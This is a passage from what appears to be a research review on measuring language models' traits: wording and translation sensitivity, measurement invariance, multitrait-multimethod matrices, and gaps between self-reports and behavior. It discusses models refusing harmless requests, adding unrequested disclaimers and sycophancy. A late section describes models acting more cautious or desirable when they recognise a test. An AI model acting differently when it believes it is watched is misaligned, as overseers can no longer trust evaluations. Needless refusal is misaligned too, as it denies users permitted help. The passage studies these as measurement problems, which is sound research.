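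Suppose σ²m and σ²mw are both 0.04, σ²e is 0.20, and the researcher collects 100 answers from each model. If all 100 answers are to one wording, G is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.002), or 0.49. If the researcher uses twenty wordings and collects five answers to each, G is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.002 + 0.002), or 0.91.

| Wordings | Answers to each | σ²mw/nw | σ²e/(nw·nr) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.49 |
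| 5 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.94 |

The sampling error is the same in every row because the total number of answers is the same. All the improvement comes from spreading the answers over more wordings. With one wording, even an unlimited number of answers would raise G only to 0.50.

The table applies to wordings that the researcher drew separately. If the twenty prompts are ten light edits of each of two scripts, and the interaction depends only on the script, the researcher should divide σ²mw by 2, not 20. G is then 0.65, lower than for five separately drawn wordings.

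G measures how well a study can tell models apart. If every model shifted toward its essay by the same amount, σ²m and G would both be zero, however large the shift. To decide whether a single model has an effect, researchers instead need the uncertainty of that model's own average, which includes variation from wordings that move all models together. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) therefore defines both a relative coefficient and an absolute one, whose error term counts every source of variation.

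Suppose a single model's average score has a variance of 0.04 between wordings, and its repeated answers have a variance of 0.20, as before. For 100 answers to one wording, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.20/100), or 0.045. Including the variation between wordings gives √(0.04 + 0.002), or 0.205, which is more than four times as large. Using twenty wordings with five answers each reduces it to 0.063. Messing's simulations of model evaluations show the same problem. As the number of test items grows, the conventional 95 percent intervals shrink, but the error from the choice of prompt and grader stays the same size, so the intervals contain the true value less and less often.

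Nobody knows these variances in advance, so Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors likely to matter. In a test with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, using one wording and asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design guided by a pilot. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on models' brand recommendations, instead treats the differences between prompts as the thing to measure and uses a similar coefficient to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

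### How much wording matters in practice

Oh and Demberg gave open models 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, each in 16 forms. The forms combined eight templates with two pairs of labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". The templates differed in such things as the order of the two outcomes, the punctuation between sections and whether the instruction ended in a question mark. Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in all 16 forms in 12.61 percent of the dilemmas, Llama 3 8B in 1.28 percent, Mistral 7B in 0.01 percent and Llama 2 7B in none.

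Consistency across all 16 forms is a strict standard. A model that guessed would meet it about 0.003 percent of the time. A model that chose its usual option 88 percent of the time, independently on each form, would meet it only about 13 percent of the time, so the figure for Llama 3.1 70B is compatible with a fairly strong leaning in the typical dilemma. Some of the inconsistency would have appeared even if Oh and Demberg had repeated a single form, because they sampled the answers with some randomness. The smaller models did much worse. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 78 percent of dilemmas when the two outcomes swapped places, as would happen if it mostly picked the same position regardless of content.

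A bias like that had distorted the results of an earlier study. In its dilemmas, the option that saved more people appeared under "Case 1" three times as often as under "Case 2", so a model that favored "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving more people. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options across the two labels, many of the apparent preferences changed substantially. Llama 3.1 70B's most consistent preferences were still for saving more lives and for saving people over pets.

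They conclude that the models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. The models could follow the instructions, since they did well across wordings when one option killed people and the other spared everyone. But a model that is nearly indifferent between saving an athlete and saving a doctor would also change its answer after a trivial edit. In that case, frequent changes indicate a weak preference, and the average over many wordings would show which option the model favors, if either.

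Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared two ways of scoring the answers. Rigid scoring matched an answer against a fixed pattern or compared the probabilities of the listed options. The alternative used a second language model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also more stable with the judge, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On mathematics problems, where rigid scoring could match equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost equally stable rankings.

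A lenient judge might make answers look more consistent than they are, so Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers from each benchmark. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers to all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong, which supports their view that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity to wording. But for about a quarter of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct, even though the average score hardly moved.

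Their result can't be applied to the car dilemmas without further checks, because moral dilemmas, unlike factual questions, have no known correct answer for a judge to compare responses with. Scoring also can't explain why Llama 2 7B chose "(B)" in every valid answer under one form of the prompt.

Results from questionnaires are also mixed. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reworded the items of two personality inventories and gave each version to several models 100 times. Overall, the models were less consistent across versions than people were, but consistency varied widely between models. DeepSeek's model was the most consistent, while ChatGLM3-6B gave systematically different scores on one version.

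Messing found that wording had very little effect in the MMLU test. Accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings, and all the terms involving wording made up 2.7 percent of the variance in the estimate. In a test of safety ratings, wording alone contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance, but its interaction with the choice of grading model contributed 12.4 percent. Wording can therefore affect how models compare even when the average differences between wordings are negligible. Factual questions with one right answer are also an easy case. For opinions and preferences, researchers should expect wording to matter until a pilot shows otherwise.

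### Three reasons for a difference between languages

Suppose the essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings by one standard deviation in English and by a third of that in Hindi. The translation may be poor, turning "true perceptions" into a phrase about eyesight. GPT-4o may misread some of the questions because it is less able in Hindi. Or it may understand both versions equally well, but the essay may have less effect on its ratings in Hindi. The language is a scope condition of the effect only in the last case.

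A model that understands one language less well than another can easily seem to have different preferences in the two. Suppose a model chooses one of two options with probability p when it reads the question correctly, but misreads a fraction g of the questions and answers those at random. It then chooses that option with probability (1 − g)p + g/2. A model that chooses to save the larger group 90 percent of the time in English, but misreads half the questions in Hindi, would therefore choose to save it only 70 percent of the time in Hindi, even though its preference is the same.

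Differences in ability between languages are large enough to matter. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested five models on moral questions with agreed answers. Their accuracy ranged from 86 to 96 percent in English and from 54 to 87 percent in Vietnamese, so at least one model was close to chance in Vietnamese if the questions had two options. The paper is wrong to treat the lack of statistically significant differences between most languages as a sign of inconsistency. A nonsignificant result isn't evidence that the languages differ, and it doesn't establish that they agree either.

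Researchers can estimate g with control questions in the same format, such as whether the essay praised Putin. They can also test reading and answering separately by pairing a Hindi essay with English questions and an English essay with Hindi questions. If the shift is small only when the questions are in Hindi, the problem is probably in the questions or the scale.

### Back-translation and measurement invariance

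In back-translation, one translator translates the English text into Hindi, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Hindi back into English. Differences between the two English texts point to places where the meaning may have shifted. The method catches omissions and outright mistakes better than it catches changes of tone. Even if the Hindi is a stilted word-for-word translation, the second English text may match the original perfectly, because the second translator can infer the original wording. If one language model does both translations, it may also undo its own mistakes when translating back into English. Having a native speaker read only the Hindi is a useful further check.

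Even a faithful translation can give scores that aren't comparable. The standard model of a questionnaire item is

x = τ + λη + ε,

where x is the score, η the trait that the item should measure, λ (the loading) the amount by which the score rises with the trait, τ (the intercept) the score when the trait is zero, and ε random error. If the Hindi words for "somewhat favorable" sound milder than the English ones, a model may choose them more readily and τ will be higher in Hindi. With a loading of 1, an intercept of 0 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, and an identical trait of 3, the expected scores are 3 and 3.5. The half-point gap says nothing about the model's opinion.

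Measurement invariance means that an item relates to the trait in the same way in every group. Psychologists test it in stages. Configural invariance requires the same items to go together in each group, metric invariance requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. For answers on a short rating scale, the analogous condition is threshold invariance, which means that the trait must reach the same level in each group before the answer moves up a point. Lin notes that the configural and metric stages are not enough for comparing average scores. He is mainly concerned with comparing models with people, but he extends the requirement to comparisons between models and between systematically varied sets of prompts, which would include translations.

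The tests need many respondents who differ in the trait, and a thousand answers from GPT-4o come from one respondent. Researchers could use many models, but models that share training are not independent respondents. It is often easier to avoid comparing raw scores. The essay effect is a difference between favorable and unfavorable essays within one language, so the intercept cancels out. If the loading is 1 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, a real shift of two units appears as two points in English and one point in Hindi. As long as both loadings are positive, researchers can compare the direction of the effect across languages, but not its size.

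### Moral choices in many languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages on 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car, presenting the two options in both orders. They compared each model's choices with those of people in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million responses worldwide. Few models matched human preferences well overall, but the degree of match was fairly similar for major and minor languages.

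This agreement is limited. How closely the model matched human preferences still varied considerably between languages, though the variation didn't follow the size of the language. And because human preferences differ between countries, a model could match German and Swahili speakers equally well while making different choices in the two languages, or make the same choices in both and match one group better. To learn whether a model has the same preferences in every language, researchers should compare its choices directly. Translation is another source of uncertainty. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate and had crowd workers rate its quality in 44 of the languages.

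*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found more divergence, with models' scores on a questionnaire about moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty) varying considerably between languages. GPT-4o-mini was relatively balanced between the languages of Western, industrialized societies and others, while two smaller open models, MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1, favored the Western group. The paper attributes the variation partly to models adapting to culture. Raw questionnaire scores can't establish this, because a translated item may produce higher or lower scores even when the underlying value is the same, and smaller models are also likely to be weaker in the less common languages.

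In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found both divergence and agreement across languages in the same models. To rule out translation as the cause, they included a set of dilemmas that exists natively in all six languages, with answers from people who speak each one. The models matched those answers best in English, with a score of 0.75 where 1 is a perfect match, and worst in Hindi, at 0.32. Arabic scored 0.47, and the other three languages fell between 0.57 and 0.63. On a set that originated in Chinese, the models did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

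Because the dilemmas were originally written in each language, translation can't explain the low match in Hindi. But poor Hindi comprehension would likely also produce a low match, and so could greater disagreement among Hindi-speaking annotators. The gap therefore doesn't yet show that the models' moral preferences are different in Hindi.

Farid and colleagues analyzed the explanations written by the best-performing model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and found that utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages. Hindi was the exception, with more reasoning from duty. A single language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the explanations, so a tendency to label any reasoning as utilitarian would have produced the same agreement. An expert checked 20 explanations in English and 20 in Hindi, and Llama's average error in scoring the type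 of reasoning was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. Llama was therefore less accurate in the one language where the result differed, and the expert didn't check the other four.

### When two languages share one source

Agreement between Hindi and English results is weaker evidence in a language model than it would be among people. Psychologists who find a bias in both Delhi and Chicago have found it in different people with largely separate upbringings, whereas a researcher who tests GPT-4o in both languages tests the same weights twice. Developers train most leading models mainly on English text, and a model may convert a Hindi prompt into internal representations that it formed mainly from English, process those, and convert the result back into Hindi. If so, a quirk learned from English text will appear in both languages. The Hindi result would then add little evidence that the effect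 holds for language models in general, or that it doesn't come from one body of text.

For example, GPT-4o might have learned from English accounts of dissonance experiments that ratings should follow essays. Such accounts are probably much rarer in Hindi, but with shared representations, what the model learned from the English ones would also affect its answers to a Hindi script. The Hindi test would still rule out explanations that depend on English vocabulary or idiom, such as an unusual response to the words "true perceptions".

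Farid and colleagues offer evidence that seems to point the other way. They searched the published training data of OLMo-2-32B for phrases that also occurred in the model's moral explanations. The matching documents with a web address were mostly in the same language as the response, at about 97 percent for English, 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. Only about 3 percent of the words in the English explanations matched the retrieved passages verbatim, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. They infer that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different, often local, training text.

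But a search for exact Chinese phrases will mostly find Chinese documents, no matter which language the model learned the underlying idea in. If OLMo had learned a moral principle from English text and expressed it in Chinese, the search would have matched the Chinese phrasing and missed the English source. Farid and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused a response.

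Training two small models, one only on English text and the other only on Hindi, would give a clearer answer. The researcher would have to remove translations from both collections, since a translated textbook would again give the two models a common source. If each model's ratings then followed its essays, the results in the two languages would be much closer to independent evidence.

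## Agreement across self-reports, choices and observed behavior

A researcher who rewords or translates the Putin script is still asking GPT-4o for its opinion. Changing the method used to elicit the behavior is a harder test, because a new method usually brings different errors.

### Five methods and their typical errors

When a model rates itself or something else on a questionnaire scale, its ratings may reflect a habit of answering a certain way more than the content of the question. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites models that agreed they were extroverts and also agreed they were introverts. It also warns that statements from standard personality tests appear word for word on the web, so a model may be repeating memorized associations.

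A forced choice between two options prevents a model from agreeing with everything. But it also makes a model with no preference pick one, so a slight bias toward one position or label can look like a preference.

Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, such as the digits 1 to 7, instead of its written answer. This removes the randomness of sampling and shows how close the alternatives were in probability, but it covers only the answers the researcher lists. If GPT-4o would most likely have declined to rate Putin, comparing its probabilities for 5 and 6 produces a rating it would seldom have written. The method also doesn't correct flaws in the prompt. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) scored a questionnaire both ways for seven models, and the probabilities correlated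 at 0.999 with the average of 30 sampled answers. Agreement that close means the averages contain little sampling error, but it doesn't show what the answers mean.

In an open task, the model does something such as drafting an encyclopedia entry or advising a user, and a person or another model scores the result. Open tasks are closer to the behavior people care about, but they add the scorer's errors to the measurement. When Contreras had language models judge how wordy other models' answers were, their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People apparently distinguished long answers from padded ones more often than the model judges did.

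Records of real use, such as the public WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations, are not scripted by an experimenter. But users decide what the model responds to, so a model popular with programmers may seem terse only because programmers ask for code. Some traits also have few chances to appear. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, left aesthetic sensitivity out of a personality study partly because people seldom discuss art or beauty with chatbots.

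### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two methods may agree about a trait only because both measure something more general. For example, if training makes a model look like a good assistant in every test, it will score high on caution, honesty and patience alike. Its caution will then seem consistent across methods, even though no test measured caution specifically. To address this problem, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

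In this invented example, a researcher measures caution and verbosity in 40 models, using a questionnaire and ratings of each model's conversations.

| | Caution, questionnaire | Verbosity, questionnaire | Caution, conversations | Verbosity, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Verbosity, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Caution, conversations | 0.60 | 0.12 | (0.80) | |
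| Verbosity, conversations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.82) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, or how consistently each measure gives the same result. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Here it is 0.60 for caution and 0.55 for verbosity, so models that describe themselves as cautious also tend to act cautiously.

Measures have discriminant validity when they do not agree strongly with measures of other traits. Self-reported caution correlates at only 0.10 with observed verbosity, and self-reported verbosity at 0.12 with observed caution. Different traits measured by the same method correlate somewhat more, at 0.30 and 0.25, perhaps because a model that tends to agree with statements agrees with those about both traits. These correlations are still lower than the 0.60 and 0.55 between different measures of the same trait. *Occupational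 Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses this kind of correlation matrix, explains this comparison as a requirement that traits influence the scores more than methods do.

If the correlation between self-reported caution and self-reported verbosity were 0.70 and the same-trait correlations were 0.10, the questionnaire would mostly measure response style. If every correlation outside the parentheses were 0.60, the methods would agree, but they would be measuring something more general than caution or verbosity.

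A simple model shows what the matrix can miss. Let a² be the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and b² the share that comes from the method. Let τ be the correlation between the two traits and ρ the correlation between the two methods' errors. The expected correlations are:

Same trait, different methods: a² + ρb²

Different traits, same method: τa² + b²

Different traits, different methods: τa² + ρb²

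Suppose the traits are unrelated (τ = 0), a² is 0.4 and b² is 0.5. With independent methods (ρ = 0), the same-trait correlation is 0.4, which is lower than the same-method correlation of 0.5, so the measures fail Campbell and Fiske's criteria. If the methods' errors correlate at 0.5, the same-trait correlation rises to 0.65 and the measures pass, although they are no better at detecting the trait. Unrelated traits measured by different methods now correlate at 0.25 instead of zero, which is a warning sign. The criteria therefore still require methods with reliability independence, because shared errors can make them easier to meet.

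The matrix also needs more than one method. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models generally met standards for both convergent and discriminant validity, but the evidence comes from a single questionnaire, with 13 statements about the usefulness and ease of use of Amazon's product recommendations and the intention to buy. Because the models' answers varied little, Li and colleagues started each run with a random answer to a random statement, then had the model answer the others one at a time with all the previous answers in view. A model that keeps its answers consistent with that random start will produce groups of related items. This may show that the model can identify which statements belong together, which was part of what Li and colleagues wanted to test, but it can't separate a trait from a way of answering.

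### Stable self-descriptions that don't predict behavior

Contreras carried out the most thorough of these comparisons between models' self-reports and their behavior. Earlier studies had found that personality questionnaires predict models' behavior poorly, but those questionnaires were written for people and measured traits that might not fit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about ways language models differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

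Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, produced five factors from 100 of the self-report items. The factors are Responsiveness (adapting to the user), Deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), Guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), Boldness (being original and opinionated), and Verbosity (adding preambles and offers of further help).

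These factors were very stable. The two halves of the runs gave nearly identical results, and every factor had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. When Contreras removed each developer's models in turn, 90 to 100 percent of the items stayed with their original factor. The one weak result came from removing OpenAI's four models, which lowered the Verbosity factor's similarity to the original to 0.61, below the 0.95 threshold for equivalence.

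Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user prompts. A panel of three language models rated all the responses on the five factors, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human ratings agreed reasonably well with the panel's, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the tested models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.18).

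Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain their weak agreement with self-reports. Given the ratings' reliability, a perfect questionnaire could have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. People rated Guardedness most consistently, but its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although its interval includes zero. Self-reported Verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

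An effect can therefore replicate across model families but not across methods. If post-training teaches most models to describe themselves in a similarly organized way, the five factors will still appear when any one developer's models are removed, whether or not the descriptions are accurate. The factor analysis covered 25 models and showed excellent reliability, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen no sign of a problem.

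The sample of 25 models is small, and several share a developer. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The data rule out a moderate average correlation, but a particular factor could still have one. Only four prompts targeted each factor.

The question format may also be partly responsible for the disagreement. Some of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four responses instead of asking for agreement with a statement. The models' rankings on scenario items were unrelated to their rankings on direct statements about the same tendency, with an average correlation of −0.07. The self-reports therefore disagree with each other, even before they are compared with behavior. Contreras allows that models may answer survey questions in a way specific to surveys, in which case another form of self-report might match behavior better.

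A correlation across models tests whether the models that report more of a trait also show more of it, whereas the essay effect is a change within one model. GPT-4o's rating of Putin and its encyclopedia entry could both become more positive after a favorable essay, even if neither measure could rank 25 models correctly.

### Judges that resemble what they judge

Contreras's results for Responsiveness raise a problem for the common use of language models as judges. Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. If Contreras had used only the model judges, the questionnaire would have looked fairly accurate.

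One explanation is pseudo-robustness. The models that describe themselves and the models that judge had similar training, so both may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Contreras used three judges from different companies and didn't let any judge rate models from its own developer. These precautions help against favoritism and individual quirks, but not against a bias that all three judges share, and agreement among the judges can't reveal such a bias.

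Differences in length, formatting and enthusiasm don't seem to explain why the self-reports agree more with the judges than with people. After Contreras controlled for these differences, the self-reports' correlation was 0.67 with the judges and 0.30 with people, and the latter was not significant.

But there is a simpler possible explanation, that self-reports, judges and people all measure one thing with different amounts of noise. Suppose their correlations with that thing are i, j and h, none of them negative. Self-reports and people then correlate at ih. The product of the other two correlations is (ij)(jh), or ihj², which can't be larger than ih because j² is at most 1. Self-reports correlate with judges at 0.53, and judges correlate with people at 0.59, so self-reports and people should correlate at about 0.31 or more. The observed correlation is only 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall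 could be chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras, who calls the pattern suggestive, didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

Human ratings are also imperfect. Raters agreed least about Responsiveness and Deference, and they saw far fewer responses than the judges did. But a study that uses one language model's answers to validate another's still needs some human ratings of the same material, because only they could expose an error that the models share.

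### Personality tests and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' self-reports with their behavior in tasks borrowed from psychology. Twelve models filled in questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also played a card game that measures risk-taking, paired names from different social groups with good and bad words, and stated their confidence in their answers to factual questions. To test for sycophancy, each model answered a moral dilemma and was then shown the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion.

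About 24 percent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often. The largest Qwen model did so 82 percent of the time and was the only model to clearly exceed chance.

Han and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of a gap between self-reports and behavior than Contreras's, because they analyzed each model separately, using 27 runs that differed only in the system prompt, the sampling temperature and chance. A single model's personality may hardly vary across such runs, which would leave little for a questionnaire to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, notes that earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in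 separate sessions, linked only by matching sampling settings. It tests whether self-reports predict behavior better when both occur in one session and when the questions concern the specific behavior instead of a broad trait.

It is also debatable whether questionnaire scores should have to predict a model's behavior in the same direction as they do in humans. If models that scored higher on agreeableness were reliably less sycophantic, Han and colleagues would count that as a mismatch, even though the questionnaire would predict behavior well. Such a result would be evidence against a humanlike trait, but the models could still have a stable trait of another kind.

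Their experiment with personas avoids the problem of too little variation. They instructed models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and self-reported agreeableness rose sharply each time, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Instructions to be self-disciplined also raised self-reported self-regulation without a reliable effect on risk-taking. For these two pairs of measures, at least, a prompt can change how a model describes itself without much change in its behavior.

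### Why simulated personas agree with themselves

Zhang and colleagues found much better agreement. They had four models play 75 well-documented people and characters, 40 of them fictional. Each persona answered a questionnaire, chose among actions in 30 everyday situations and wrote replies to 18 open questions. A language model judged the written replies. All three methods measured the same six aspects of personality, including assertiveness and respectfulness.

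They applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to each aspect and each pair of methods, for every model and five ways of describing the personas, giving 360 tests. The same-trait correlation was significantly above zero in 99 percent of the tests. It exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79 percent, and those between different traits measured by the same method in 71 percent. All three conditions held in 68 percent of the tests. In two further sets of personas, which Zhang and colleagues built from real chat records, all three held in 75 and 63 percent.

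Success depended heavily on the trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three sets. The correlation for creative imagination exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18 percent of its tests on the well-documented personas. The 360 tests reuse the same 75 personas, so their results are far from independent.

Unlike a model's own traits, an assigned persona gives every answer a common source in the prompt. A model told to be Sheldon Cooper, the abrasive physicist from a television comedy, can use that description in the questionnaire, the choices and the open replies. Agreement among them is therefore mainly evidence that the model follows the description consistently. Self-reports and behavior correlated more strongly when the prompt stated the persona's traits outright (0.92) than when it contained only raw dialogue (0.74).

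Personas also probably differ more than models do, and larger differences are easier to detect. Suppose two methods each add an error with a variance of 1. If the trait has a variance of 4 among personas, the methods will correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If its variance among models is only 0.4, they will correlate at 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 0.29. But smaller differences among models can't fully explain Contreras's result, because people could see consistent differences in Guardedness that the self-reports missed.

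Han and colleagues' personas probably gave different results because the tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues wrote their situations and open questions to measure the same six aspects as the questionnaire, and the open questions asked the persona to describe its behavior. In Han and colleagues' task, which never mentioned agreeableness, models had to keep or change an answer under pressure from a user. A persona may carry over much more easily to questions about what it would do than to tasks where the model has to act.

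Zhang and colleagues warn that one model produced all three profiles of each persona, so a shared style could inflate the agreement between them. With raw dialogue, a persona's behavior correlated with its self-report at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with personality ratings from an online community at only 0.47 to 0.55. The shared style or errors in the community's ratings could explain the difference, and the researchers say they can't separate the two.

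The personas are still useful for testing the methods. If a questionnaire and a set of situations can't detect a trait that the prompt states, their failure to agree about a model's own traits means little. They can detect respectfulness when the prompt states it, so a disagreement about that trait would be more informative.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed situations. A mismatch may come from the model itself or from the answers the researcher allowed.

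In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models across 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, the models compared the values in pairs. For revealed preferences, they chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. In some versions the model had to choose, while in others it could also answer that it had no preference or that the answer depended on the circumstances.

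When both tests forced a choice, agreement between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers only in the stated test improved agreement markedly, raising the rank correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in both tests reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

Forced choice had hidden how often models were indifferent. When neutral answers were allowed, models gave them in at least 48 percent of the stated comparisons, and some gave them every time. A forced answer is close to noise if the model would otherwise have answered neutrally, so removing such answers leaves a ranking based on comparisons in which the model has a preference. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained to rank 16 values. The low correlations in that version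 are therefore poor evidence that stated and revealed preferences conflict.

The relationship between a model's capability and the agreement between what it stated and what it chose depended on the answer options. In the version with the best match, more capable models showed closer agreement (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), which could suggest that models acquire coherent values as they improve. The correlation was −0.2 when both tests forced a choice and about zero when neither did. Researchers who pick the answer options after seeing the correlations could therefore support almost any view of the gap between statements and choices.

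Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of 16 abstract values into its instructions before the dilemmas. The match between the model's choices and its ranking seldom improved and often got worse, with consistent declines in the Claude models. Supplying a description works very well when personas answer questions about themselves, but here it was not enough to make choices in particular cases follow the ranking.

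### Measurement phantoms

Lin, who also wrote *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical regularity in a model's output that researchers mistake for a genuine psychological phenomenon. A phantom can be perfectly repeatable, like the preference for poetry that came only from the order of the options.

Contreras's five factors show that a phantom isn't always an artifact. They are a repeatable feature of how 25 models describe themselves, and a theory of self-description could reasonably try to explain them. They are phantoms when someone treats them as facts about how cautious or bold the models are.

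Lin requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a model to find anxious passages in patients' letters needs to show that it sorts them accurately and reliably. To claim that the model itself shows an anxiety-like pattern, the researcher also needs, among other things, convergent and discriminant evidence. Claiming that the model simulates anxious people requires a match with data from such people. Claiming that it works like an anxious mind requires experiments showing that altering the model's internal processes changes its behavior as predicted.

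He also recommends using a plain name until the evidence supports a more ambitious one. In his worked example, he relabels what a study of "LLM selfhood" measures as "self-referential response consistency". By the same rule, Lehr and colleagues' result would be called a shift in ratings toward the essay until other methods connect it with selfhood.

Lin thinks questionnaires may suit language models badly, so he doesn't conclude from their failures that models have no stable traits. He cites a study that adapted an association test to 5,000 neutral words and found correlations above 0.85 between the scores and the sentiment of text the models later wrote. This result is encouraging, but both measures concern the positive or negative tone of words, so they are more alike than a questionnaire and a card game are. Also, if researchers blame every failure on an unsuitable method, they can keep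 changing methods until two agree. Choosing the methods before seeing the results, and testing them on a model with a known trait, would reduce this risk.

### When several methods look like tests

Questionnaires, forced choices and open laboratory tasks can share an error despite their different formats, because all of them may contain signs that the conversation is a test. A model may respond to those signs by giving more careful or more admirable answers. Contreras cites work by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues in which models' personality scores moved toward the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items. The effect appeared to depend on the models detecting an evaluation, and was larger in more capable models.

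Suppose a model acts cautiously 95 percent of the time when it believes it is being tested and 60 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80 percent of the trials in each of three laboratory methods as tests, all three will show caution in about 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60, or 88 percent of trials. If it mistakes only 5 percent of real conversations for tests, its rate of caution in ordinary use will be about 62 percent. All three methods will therefore overestimate that rate by about 26 percentage points, even though they agree closely with one another.

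The multitrait-multimethod matrix may not reveal that models changed their responses because they recognized a test. If recognition raised every desirable trait equally in every model, it would distort the averages but leave the correlations across models unchanged. If some models recognized tests more often than others, the matrix would show unrelated desirable traits correlating across methods. But if recognition affected only caution, the result would look exactly like convergent validity for caution.

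Two methods can also disagree because the model recognizes one of them as a test. A personality questionnaire is obviously a test, while Contreras's prompts resembled ordinary requests, so this recognition could explain part of the gap between self-report and behavior. However, Contreras presented each questionnaire item in a new conversation, which should have limited any effect that builds up over many items.

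To find out whether a model responds differently when it appears to be tested, an experimenter needs to vary how much the situation resembles a test while keeping the task the same. One way is to have the model continue a real conversation in which a user asks about Putin, then compare the result with its response to a copy that adds a rating scale or a statement that researchers will score the answer. A difference would show that the signs of a test matter. No difference would show only that the added signs had no effect, since the model may already have treated the original conversation as a test. Asking the model whether it did would produce another self-report, and the question itself suggests a test. Records of conversations that took place before anyone planned the study avoid this problem, so they are worth including even though the experimenter could not control what users asked.

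## Agreement between behavior and internal measures

Questionnaires, forced choices and open tasks all score what a model writes, so a model that recognizes a test can distort the results of all three. Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure its internal processing between the prompt and the answer. These measures avoid the errors of rating scales and graders, but only if the researchers didn't build them from the same ratings or with the same grader.

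### Probes, steering and patching

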